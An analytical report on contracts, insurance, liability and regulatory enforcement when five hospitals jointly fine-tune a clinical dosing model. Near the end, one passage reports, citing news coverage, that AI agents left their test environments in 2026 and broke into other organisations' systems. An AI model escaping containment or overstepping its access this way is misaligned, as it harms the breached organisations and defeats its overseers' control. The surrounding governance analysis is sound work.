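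EUCAIM, the European cancer imaging federation, has published much more detailed rules for the hospitals that contribute data and for those who train AI on it. Martínez Martínez describes two contracts. A hospital signs a data transfer agreement if it copies its data to one of EUCAIM's repositories, or a data sharing agreement if it keeps the data on its own computers, as in federated learning. The hospital's legal representative has to sign either contract, because the scientist in charge of a project usually has no authority to bind the hospital.

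The hospital is responsible for ensuring that its data have a lawful origin and are properly anonymised. EUCAIM accepts statements from the hospital's data protection officer on some points, but checks the anonymisation and security itself. If a hospital fails a check or does not provide the required documents, EUCAIM can delay, suspend or revoke its permission. This gives EUCAIM real power over data quality, but mostly over privacy and technical format, so properly anonymised records that list the wrong dose could pass every check.

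EUCAIM has separate rules for those who use the data. Their institution must accept EUCAIM's terms, and each user must promise to follow the security rules and not to try to identify patients. Anyone who wants to train an AI tool must define its purpose at the outset and show how close it is to market, because a research prototype and a commercial product need different approvals. EUCAIM may also require evidence that the tool is robust.

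EUCAIM's rules come closest to covering a model's later behaviour where they deal with finished software on its platform. According to Martínez Martínez, the supplier must:

- warn users about experimental software, including limits on its accuracy and reliability
- correct security weaknesses promptly and cooperate with investigations after an incident
- submit new documents when it changes the software, so that EUCAIM can review its authorisation.

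EUCAIM should also keep a register of authorised software. A coordinator that followed the same rules would have had to tell hospital B if it had tested the joint model on only a few kidney patients. But these duties fall on the software's supplier, not on the hospitals whose data trained it. The handbook states that suppliers, EUCAIM and users may all face liability, but it does not set out how they would share a loss or who must investigate if a tool trained on the platform makes mistakes in a clinic years later.

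General advice on federated learning has a similar gap. Malpetti and colleagues recommend an agreement that covers data sharing, ownership of the results, the duties of outside companies with access to the system, and the parties' responsibilities towards patients, but the danger they discuss is a breach of privacy. If a patient withdraws consent, they suggest removing that patient's data from future analyses, which would leave any model already trained on the data unchanged.

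### Misused records and faulty models

Data-sharing consortia's agreements are a good guide to controlling members' conduct but a much weaker one for a model's behaviour, because they assume that someone can trace a breach to a member and that removing that member ends most of the danger.

| | Misused patient record | Wrong dose from a joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the source | A log of who requested the record, when and for what stated purpose | Usually none, unless the parties stored the updates or can retrain the model |
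| Breach of a rule | The requester gave a false purpose | Perhaps none; every hospital's records may be accurate |
| Effect of suspending the member | It can no longer request records | It can no longer send updates, but the released model stays the same |
| Undoing the damage | Delete the copies, if nobody has passed them on | Withdraw the model or train it again |

The contrast in the first row is only partial. In the SelfRx case, investigators used the logs to find a directory entry, but not the person who had used it. They still knew which entry to block. With two harmless updates, there would be no such entry, and suspending hospital C or D would punish a hospital that had followed the rules.

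The rule that a network is responsible for its participants' conduct applies best to joint fine-tuning, because it doesn't depend on tracing a fault to one participant. A record-exchange network can check its participants' identities and business purposes, and a fine-tuning coordinator can similarly require proof of data checks before it accepts an update. But the rule offers little protection if the coordinator is insolvent.

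Limits on liability are harder to transfer. TEFCA's cap depends on the number of incidents, which is fairly easy to count when somebody steals a batch of records. Suppose a joint model gives 40 patients at three hospitals the wrong dose over a year, and each patient loses $200,000. If one faulty release counts as one incident, then under a cap like TEFCA's the coordinator owes the hospitals only $2 million of the $8 million. If each patient counts as a separate incident, the annual limit applies and the coordinator owes $5 million.

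The greatest difference appears when a member leaves. GuardDog can delete the records it obtained, but hospital E cannot remove its contribution from a model that all five hospitals have installed. The coordinator cannot go back to a version from before E joined, because E took part from the first round. Until the other hospitals have retrained the model without E, they must either use a suspect model or go without one.

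ONC's agreement for TEFCA covers a simpler form of this problem. A network that leaves may be unable to return or destroy the data it received because they have been mixed with its own. Under the agreement, it must then protect the data for as long as it holds them. That works for confidentiality because the network that has the data is the one that must keep them safe. The shared model is a harder case because, after E leaves, the other hospitals hold the model but only E has the records that could explain the wrong dose.

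Under DESCA, a partner that leaves must keep granting the others access to its contributions as if it had stayed, so E could not stop B from using the joint model. But the standard text does not require E to keep its training records or to help with an investigation years later. Under TEFCA, a network's responsibility for its participants ends six years after the network leaves. If E left in 2027 under a similar term, its responsibility would end in 2033, even if B was still using a model trained on E's records.

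## Writing the safety duties into the agreement

Existing consortium agreements contain little about how a model may behave later, so the five hospitals would have to write many of the terms themselves. They cannot safely leave gaps for general contract law to fill. According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data contracts*, that law does not address questions specific to data, which leaves the parties unsure of their rights and duties.

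A contract can assign each task to a named party, give the others the right to see how that party did it, and shift losses between members. But it binds only those who sign it, so hospital B's patient can still sue anyone the law makes liable.

A contract also cannot remove a statutory duty. Suppose the coordinator is the manufacturer under device law, and hospital E agrees in the contract to take responsibility for its own records. The authorities can still act against the coordinator if the program is faulty, and that clause only helps the coordinator recover money from E. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) warns that a court can set aside any term that breaks EU or national law.

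Some one-sided terms are also unenforceable. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* explains that, under the EU's Data Act, an unfair term that one enterprise imposes on another does not bind the second enterprise. E might use this rule if the coordinator had made it accept every loss as a condition of joining, but it would first have to persuade a court that a hospital is an enterprise and that the clause concerns data.

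### The available templates

Article 25(4) of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to recommend model terms for agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The AI Office appears not to have published any by early December 2026. In the June 2026 paper on information sharing, Schnurr recommends what the terms should cover, but he is writing about supply chains, in which each company sells something to the next. The five hospitals differ because they both supply the coordinator and use what it makes.

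The closest official text is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position. It is for public bodies that buy AI from an outside supplier. The five hospitals could copy several of its terms:

- The supplier tests the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's own environment.
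- The supplier corrects the system immediately if it has reason to think that it breaches the contract.
- The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification.

The clause on training data is less useful, because it assumes the supplier has full access to the data. A drafting note says the parties need other arrangements if only the buyer holds the data, but doesn't suggest any. The indemnities cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, so they would not cover an overdose. Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that such clauses carry the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts.

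In October 2026 the European Commission also published model contract terms under the Data Act, including a set for voluntary sharing of any kind of data. They assume that one party gives data to another. E would give only an update, so the terms would need rules for the update and the resulting model.

### A lead hospital, a separate entity or a contract among equals

Hospital A could lead the project by signing a contract with each of the other four, running the training and releasing the program under its own name. It already has staff, assets and insurance, and will probably still exist in ten years. But it would have to judge its own records, which make up 40 per cent of the total, and a large claim from another hospital's patient could reduce the money available for Hospital A's own patients. If the other four had contracts only with Hospital A, Hospital B might be unable to enforce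 Hospital E's promises.

The hospitals could instead create a company or an association, or become members of the non-profit coordinator. Members normally risk only the money they have agreed to contribute, although a patient can still sue a hospital for its own negligence. This limit makes it easier for a small hospital to join, but it is bad for the patient if the entity has neither money nor insurance.

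Under a contract among equals, the five hospitals would make promises directly to each other without setting up a new body. They would still need a manufacturer, which under device law must be a natural or legal person. If they put all five names on the program, each might have a manufacturer's duties. In some countries, a court could also treat the project as a partnership and make every member liable for its debts.

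| | Lead hospital | Separate entity | Contract among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the patient would probably sue over the program | Hospital A | The entity | The hospital named as manufacturer, or all five |
| Who would insure the program | Hospital A, with the others paying part of the premium | The entity | All five under one policy, or each separately, with a risk of gaps |
| Who could stop the program everywhere | Hospital A | The entity's board, or an officer it appoints | Nobody without a vote, unless the contract gives one person that power |

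Under all three arrangements, the patient could also sue B for careless treatment, and B would need its usual insurance for that.

A separate entity would suit the five hospitals best, as long as it is insured and its members promise to cover at least part of any shortfall. The entity can be the manufacturer, and its board can judge all five hospitals by the same rules. The hospitals should also make the entity's main agreement binding between themselves, so that Hospital B can enforce Hospital E's promises even if the entity does not.

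Stopping the program should be easier than restarting it. The board could appoint a safety officer who could suspend a version at all five hospitals at once, but only the board could lift the suspension. A false alarm would mean that clinicians had to write the instructions themselves for a few days.

### One owner and one checker for each duty

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a similar problem, how to divide responsibility within a single company. The code gives providers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, one of its measures divides responsibility among four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

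The joint model is far too small for that measure to apply, but the roles are still useful. The entity's board could handle oversight. Whoever performs a task would own its risks, the safety officer would support and monitor the owners, and an outside auditor would provide assurance. A company can assign these roles to its employees, but the coordinator cannot give orders to E's staff, so E has to accept its role in the contract.

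The table below assumes that the coordinator is a separate entity with all five hospitals on its board.

| Duty | Owner | Checker | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Each hospital, for its own records | Outside auditor | Signed fingerprint of the dataset; checks made and errors found |
| Screening of updates | Coordinator | Outside auditor | Screening rule; updates accepted and refused in each round |
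| Pre-release testing | Coordinator | Safety officer | Test cases and results, with kidney patients listed separately |
| Local validation | Each hospital that uses the program | Coordinator | Results on the hospital's own patients with its own settings |
| Release approval | Board | Safety officer, who can block a release | Signed decision with version number and known limits |
| Monitoring | Each hospital that uses the program | Safety officer | Logs and monthly error counts |
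| Incident notice | Hospital where the error occurred | Safety officer | Time of discovery, time of notice and version used |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Coordinator | Each hospital, which confirms the change | Archived versions and the date each hospital switched |
| Retirement | Board | Outside auditor | Final date, copies deleted and files kept |

The safety officer should report to the board, not to the staff who train the model. Otherwise, the coordinator would in effect be checking its own tests.

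*Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) suggests a looser division of responsibility for networks of hospital AI agents. Contributing institutions might jointly answer for quality, while each care provider answers for what it does with its own patients. The individual duty fits B well, but the shared duty is weaker because a hospital can neglect it, hoping the others will perform it.

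The contract could make each hospital compare 300 randomly chosen dosing records with the guidelines, because a promise to supply "good data" would be too vague to enforce. If 1 per cent of E's records were wrong, a sample of that size would contain at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. An auditor could repeat the check on some of the same records. The check would not reveal records that are correct but misleading, such as doses for dialysis patients, so each hospital should also have to report any unusual groups of patients.

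These checks need a budget. A separate measure in the code of practice requires providers to give the people in the four roles enough staff, money, computing power and information. In the earlier example, the checks cost each hospital €30,000 a year, which is 75 cents per record for A but €6 per record for E. If the consortium paid for the checks from its common budget, E would have less reason to skip them.

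Secure aggregation makes screening difficult because the coordinator cannot see E's update. E could test its locally trained model on a fixed set of invented kidney patients before sending the update, and report the result. The coordinator would refuse updates from any hospital whose result fell below the threshold. Two updates that are dangerous only in combination would both pass, so the coordinator still has to test the combined model.

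Monitoring works better if the coordinator can compare hospitals. Suppose each hospital has to suspend the program after two wrong doses in a month. If all five hospitals see one each, none has to act, despite five errors in total. A second threshold for the total would catch this.

### What the parties have to tell each other

Schnurr distinguishes between "push" terms, under which a supplier volunteers information, and "pull" terms, under which the other party has to ask. Push terms are useful when the other party may not know the information exists. E should therefore have to tell the coordinator, unprompted, if it discovers wrong doses in its records or changes how it records doses. Pull terms suit an investigation, in which the coordinator may have questions that nobody could have predicted.

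For training data, the information could include what kind of data a supplier used, which quality checks it made, what gaps it knows of and how it tested for bias. E could supply this without showing anyone a patient's file. Schnurr also wants information to flow back to suppliers. Without that, E would never hear about B's patient.

Under the code of practice, an incident report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The hospitals could use this list, but they would have to change the recipient and the timing, because these reports go from one company to the AI Office. Within 24 hours, B could send the other four hospitals the version number, the draft and the notes it gave the program, with names removed, and leave the root cause until later. If B waited until it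 had found the root cause, the other hospitals might keep using the program in the meantime.

Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. The AI Act requires the provider to investigate but does not expressly oblige everyone in the value chain to help. He recommends that agreements set out in advance what happens if a supplier cannot or will not give the information needed for the investigation.

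For example, if E did not answer within ten days, the auditor could inspect its files, and the coordinator could leave E out of the next version. E would remain a member and would still have to answer. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a template for AI contracts, likewise lists suspension events separately from termination events.

### Warranties, indemnities and caps

Suppose the coordinator has compensated B's patient under product liability law and wants to recover the €1 million from the hospitals.

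A warranty is a promise that something is true. E should not warrant that its update is safe, because the danger may appear only when the coordinator combines it with the others. E can warrant that it checked the 300 records and corrected the errors it found. If that is false, the coordinator could claim damages but would normally have to prove that the missing check led to the loss.

An indemnity can avoid that problem. The hospitals could agree that any member that skipped an agreed check must cover the coordinator's losses from wrong doses, even if nobody can show whose records were to blame. This could be unfair to a hospital whose records were harmless, so the contract could release a hospital that has the model retrained without its records and shows that the error is just as common. E would then have to cover the losses if it could not produce this evidence, which is reasonable if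 it broke a promise that it could easily have kept.

Few small hospitals would accept an unlimited indemnity, so the members might cap what each can owe at €200,000. Five times €200,000 is €1 million, which makes the cap look sufficient. But only the hospitals that skipped the checks have to pay:

| Hospitals that skipped the checks | Coordinator recovers | Coordinator still bears |
|---|---|---|
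| E | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| A and E | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| All five | €1,000,000 | Nothing |

If E alone was careless, the coordinator therefore bears four fifths of the loss. If B had paid the patient instead, it could recover at most €800,000, because only four other hospitals could contribute. If the coordinator became insolvent before paying, the patient would have to find another liable party or go uncompensated.

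The €200,000 cap is also too low to make the €30,000 checks worthwhile, since in the earlier example they pay for themselves only if a hospital stands to lose at least €300,000. A sensible compromise would be to keep that cap for honest mistakes and raise it to €1 million for a hospital that skipped an agreed check.

If the patient sued E for negligence and won the full €1 million, the cap would not protect E. It could even limit what E could recover from the others.

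### Insurance for a shared model

Insurance can cover what the caps leave out. Suppose the coordinator has a policy that pays up to €3 million a year, and the coordinator must pay the first €100,000 of each claim. The insurer would then pay €900,000 towards the loss suffered by B's patient, and the coordinator would pay €100,000.

But a shared model can harm patients at several hospitals at once. If the same version caused a €1 million loss at each of the five, the claims would total €5 million and the policy would leave at least €2 million uncovered. Rolling the model back quickly after the second overdose would keep the total within the limit.

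The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, recommends measuring similar risks in finance. Its measures include how many institutions use a common model and how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse errors. An insurer that used these measures for the five hospitals might lower the premium if a yearly drill showed that all five could switch versions within a day.

The policy should cover the hospitals as well as the coordinator. Otherwise, the insurer might pay the patient and then sue hospital E to recover the money. But if the policy protected E whatever it did, E would again have little reason to make the checks. The policy could therefore still let the insurer claim, up to the higher cap, from a hospital that had skipped them.

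### A member that wants its influence removed

Suppose hospital C leaves the consortium and wants the others to remove its influence from the joint model. Even if the coordinator has stored C's updates, subtracting them is not enough, because the other hospitals computed their later updates from a model that C had already changed.

An example with one parameter and two equally weighted hospitals shows why. The parameter starts at 0. The value that best fits A's records is 0, and the value that best fits C's is 1. In each round, local training at each hospital moves the parameter halfway towards the value that best fits that hospital's records.

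| Round | Start | A's update | C's update | Average change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

C's updates added 0.25 in the first round and 0.1875 in the second. Subtracting both from 0.375 leaves −0.0625, whereas the parameter would have stayed at 0 if A had trained alone. A's second-round update partly corrected C's influence, and subtracting C's updates does not remove that correction.

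The reliable method is to train again from the base model without C's records. This needs little computing. The hospitals' fine-tuning took about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than three days' work for one processor that performs 100 trillion a second. Most of the work is in organising the training and testing the result. The new version may also be worse, because its training data has 15,000 fewer records.

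C should therefore be free to stop contributing at any time, but not to make the others give up the current version immediately. The coordinator could leave C out of the next planned version and retire the old one once the new one has passed its tests. If C's records had been unlawful or dangerous, the others would have to retrain early, and C should pay for this if it was at fault. C would also have to keep its records and remain liable for the versions it helped to train. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid a claim by leaving as soon as it discovered a fault.

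### A member that keeps a modified copy

Suppose instead that C has already retuned its copy on its own patients' data when the coordinator recalls the original because of wrong doses. C says that its version is different and keeps using it. C may be right, but the retuning could also have left the fault in place.

Allowing modified copies on conditions would be better than forbidding them, because C may have good reason to adapt the program to its patients. C would have to tell the coordinator about its copy, give the copy a separate version number and take over all the coordinator's duties for it. After a recall, C would have to stop using the copy until it passed the test that the original failed.

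C should also cover any losses its changes cause the others. The coordinator has to archive every version, including those it has recalled, so that an investigator can compare C's copy with the original.

If C leaves, it should either delete its copy of the model or keep it at its own risk, without using the consortium's name. The European Commission's procurement clauses let the buyer demand proof that a supplier has destroyed certain datasets, but they do not cover a model trained on those datasets, so the five hospitals would need to add that requirement. C cannot fully prove deletion, because it could have made another copy, but a signed statement from its legal representative would make a later breach easier to punish. If the coordinator had published the joint model openly, it could not recall the copies that outsiders had downloaded.

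### A defect that appears after the coordinator has dissolved

Suppose the coordinator releases the program in 2029 and dissolves in 2032, when its grant runs out. In 2034 hospital B discovers the wrong dose. Nobody runs the tests any more or has the authority to recall the program, and the coordinator cannot pay anyone.

The hospitals can prevent much of this by giving every version an expiry date, after which they must stop using it unless the board renews it. The agreement should also require the coordinator to name a successor before it dissolves. If hospital A accepts, it takes over the archived versions, the test results and the power to recall the program, along with a manufacturer's duties. If nobody accepts, all five hospitals must retire the program before the coordinator dissolves.

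The hospitals could adapt two terms from the European Commission's clauses. One requires a supplier to hand over the system's logs when the contract ends. The other, which is optional, requires the supplier to give a buyer that continues to use the system the information needed to manage its risks. Both terms depend on the supplier still existing, so the coordinator should deposit the files with an independent custodian at each release.

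Ten years would be a reasonable minimum for keeping safety records. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code keep theirs for at least ten years. The Product Liability Directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after release, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The insurance also needs an extension, because many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. The coordinator would have to buy "run-off" cover, which pays for later claims, while it still had the money. Each hospital could also promise to pay up to €200,000 towards a patient's uninsured loss, whether or not it was at fault. Together, these promises would cover the full €1 million, as long as all five hospitals could still pay. The hospitals could then recover the money from any of them that had skipped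 its checks.

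## Who can enforce the duties

The five hospitals' agreement protects patients only if someone enforces it. The other members could do so first, but several authorities, the insurer and the patient also have their own powers.

| Enforcer | Whom it can reach | What it can demand to see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow members | Whoever signed the agreement | The audits, reports and logs the agreement provides for | Suspension, exclusion from the next version, payment of losses |
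| National market surveillance authority | Providers and deployers of AI systems; for devices, also the manufacturer's suppliers | Documentation and data sets; source code as a last resort | Correction, withdrawal, recall, fines |
| EU AI Office | Mainly providers of general-purpose models | Documentation and the model itself | Changes to the model, withdrawal, recall, fines |
| Data protection authority | Controllers and processors | Personal data and anything else it needs for its task | A ban on processing, erasure, fines |
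| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Device manufacturers; hospitals, for incident reports | Design, test and complaint records | Recalls and fines; seizures and injunctions through a court |
| US health privacy office | Health providers, health insurers and their contractors | Records of how they protect patient data | Corrective plans, fines |
| US state attorney general | Companies and other organisations active in the state | Documents and testimony | Penalties and injunctions, usually through a court |
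| Insurer | Its policyholder | Whatever the policy requires | A higher premium, exclusions, refusal to pay |
| Injured person | The parties they sue | Evidence that a court orders them to disclose | Compensation |

Members can act quickly because they do not have to show that anyone broke the law. But they also have reasons not to act. Hospital B may want hospital E's records for the next version of the model, and a member that demands an audit of E can expect to be audited in return.

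### National authorities and fines

National authorities enforce the AI Act's rules for AI systems, while the European Commission enforces those for general-purpose models. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The delay matters less for medical devices, because the authority that already supervises them normally enforces the Act for them too, according to the *Article 74* page of the Commission's online edition of the Act.

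*Article 99* of the Act sets three ceilings for fines:

- €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI
- €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the coordinator had an annual income of €2 million and neglected its risk management, it would face a fine of at most €60,000 (3% of its income) as a small enterprise, although the wrong dose cost €1 million. But the EU definition of a small enterprise normally excludes organisations in which public bodies control at least a quarter of the votes. If each of the five hospitals has one vote and two are public, public bodies control 40% of the votes, so the maximum fine could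 be €15 million.

The July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council extended the second ceiling on fines to the Article 25 duties to help a new provider and to agree in writing with suppliers on the help they will give. These fines apply to "providers and operators". Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An authority could therefore fine the coordinator for having no written agreement with E, if E counts as a supplier, but it probably could not fine E for the same omission if E only contributed updates.

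### Public hospitals

Article 99 also lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, and EU data protection law has a similar rule. A private hospital could therefore face a large fine for a mistake that would bring no fine for a public hospital in another member state.

There is a reasonable case for sparing public hospitals from fines, which would take money from patient care and return it to the state. However, an exemption leaves their managers with less to fear from neglecting a duty. The authority can still order a public hospital to correct its practice or stop using the program, and the patient can still sue.

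Hospital A should not rely on such an exemption if it takes over as coordinator. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, has no exception for public bodies. If A became the provider of the joint model, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can test the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can then require the provider to correct a breach or, in the most serious cases, to withdraw or recall the model.

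The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the testers wide access, which may include the model's parameters and the computers that run it. The provider may have to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement.

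In the invented case, these powers apply to the base-model supplier but probably not to the coordinator, whose fine-tuning used far too little computing to make it the provider of a new model. The powers would add little to the investigation, because anyone can download the base model and run it on the patient's notes. The AI Office might learn more about the supplier's training data, but a wrong dose does not by itself put the supplier in breach of the Act.

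If the consortium did count as the provider, it would have to answer questions even without legal personality. The European Commission's *Article 91* places that duty on the people authorised to represent such a provider by law or by its statutes. An informal consortium may have no statutes, so the hospitals should name a representative in their agreement.

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it does not supervise medical devices. For the systems it supervises, it can order a company to preserve data and documents. That power would be useful against E, but the amendments do not expressly give it to national authorities. The office also has a staffing problem. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

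### Data protection authorities

A data protection authority can inspect hospital E from the first day of training, because E and the coordinator are probably joint controllers. It can enter E's premises, examine patient files and stop the training. For serious breaches it can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

But the authority can use these powers only to enforce data protection law. Suppose a doctor at E once prescribed too high a dose and E's file says so. The file is accurate, as data protection law requires, so the authority would have no reason to order a correction, even though the file is a bad example for training a model.

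### Enforcers in the United States

If the hospitals were in the United States, the FDA could inspect the coordinator's records and order a recall, but only if the program counted as a device. Hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death that a device may have caused. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device.

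The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services enforces the federal privacy rules on patient records. It could act if E had disclosed patients' names without permission, but not if the model had learned a wrong dose from records that E had used lawfully. If E had properly removed everything that identified patients, the office would have no authority over those records.

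State attorneys general have more freedom because they can use general consumer protection law. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' notes for hospitals, after alleging that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. The coordinator could face a similar case if it advertised the program as safe for kidney patients without having tested it on them. E would be much less likely to face one because it advertised nothing.

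### Insurers and injured people

An insurer can refuse to cover a hospital unless the hospital keeps its dataset and test results, and it can set this condition before training begins, although it cannot search the hospital. After paying a claim, the coordinator's insurer might also sue E.

The patient can claim compensation in court. The patient can also complain to a market surveillance authority, a right listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*. A complaint costs little and could prompt an inspection that the patient could not carry out, but the authority does not award compensation. The same chapter of the AI Act protects people who report breaches, which could matter at E, where a data manager may be the only person who knows that the hospital skipped its checks.

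### Who reports when each hospital sees a fragment

An authority can investigate only if it hears of the problem. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

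A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Hospital B could therefore have to file the full report if the coordinator had dissolved.

For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The coordinator would instead report the overdose under device law, which has similar time limits. EU device law does not oblige hospitals to report, although some countries do.

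Suppose that in one month clinicians at A correct four wrong doses before the patients leave, clinicians at D correct three, and B misses one. Under the AI Act, an error in treatment is a serious incident only if it seriously harms a patient, so the seven corrected doses do not count. The Medical Device Regulation's definition also includes incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so some or all of the seven may count there. But if A and D treat their corrections as routine and tell nobody, the coordinator will know about and report only B's error, and the errors that would reveal a pattern will stay in the two hospitals' files.

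The coordinator should report the pattern. Device law also requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in non-serious incidents. The hospitals should therefore include corrected errors as well as injuries in the monthly error counts under their agreement, and send those counts to the coordinator.

Until the provider has told the authority about the incident, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule may not cover the records used to train the system. E could correct its dosing records the day after the incident, perhaps with good intentions, and destroy the best evidence of what the model had learned.

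### Investigating the wrong dose

Suppose the device authority in B's country opens an investigation in 2029, once the AI Act's duties for devices apply. The hospitals used secure aggregation, so the coordinator saw only the sum of their updates.

| Order | Likely result |
|---|---|
| B must hand over its log of the draft | Works if B still has the log, which should show whether the program received the kidney test |
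| A, C, D and E must hand over their logs | Works, but takes four more orders because each hospital holds only its own |
| The coordinator must hand over its archived versions and test results | Works; the authority can run every version on the same patient's notes |
| The coordinator must hand over its source code | Works if documents and tests have not been enough; the code shows how the coordinator weighted the updates, but not what E sent |
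| The coordinator must hand over E's updates | Finds nothing, because the coordinator never saw them separately |
| The coordinator must hand over the training records | Finds nothing, because the records never left the hospitals |
| E must hand over its training records and its own copies of the updates | Works if the authority has power over E and E has kept them |

The AI Act requires the provider to give the authority full access to training data. If the coordinator is the provider, threatening it with a fine would not secure access, because the coordinator does not have that data.

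The authority has a better chance under device law, which lets it inspect a manufacturer's suppliers and, where necessary, the premises of professional users. E is arguably a supplier, and it is a professional user if its clinicians use the program. If E is in another country, B's authority would need help from the authority there. The AI Act also provides for joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries.

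If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the base model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Article 75 of the Act requires the office to pass on, within 30 days, whatever it considers relevant.

No rule clearly allows the authority to make the hospitals retrain the model without E's records. But the authority can keep the program off the market until the coordinator shows that the fault is gone, which gives the coordinator a strong reason to persuade the hospitals to cooperate.

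The authority can protect patients without finding out whose records caused the error. It can justify stopping the program if B's log shows that the program had the kidney test result and the archived version gives the same wrong dose again.

### Years of training before release

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. It also exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research. If the hospitals begin training in 2027 and release the program in 2031, the authorities that enforce the Act may have no power over the project for those four years.

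The first exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. B could try the program on old discharge letters without coming under the Act, but giving the program's drafts to patients would probably bring B under it. It is harder to classify a trial in which the program writes drafts for current patients and no clinician sees them.

The same exemption is disputed in the case of AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether the Act covers such tests, while people familiar with the planned EU investigations say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

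Exempting the hospitals' early work makes some sense because a model that nobody uses cannot give a patient the wrong dose. But the exemption also covers the years when the hospitals decide which records to use, whether to hide their updates from the coordinator and what to keep. The coordinator must have technical documentation before release, so it has some reason to keep good notes. E has no such duty if it only contributes.

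Data protection law applies throughout, but it does not require E to keep a copy of its training data for a later safety investigation. It may even require E to delete data it no longer needs. The agreement or the insurance policy therefore has to require E to keep that copy from the first round, and E needs a lawful basis to keep it. If the hospitals wait until 2031 to discuss this, E may have replaced its record system by then.
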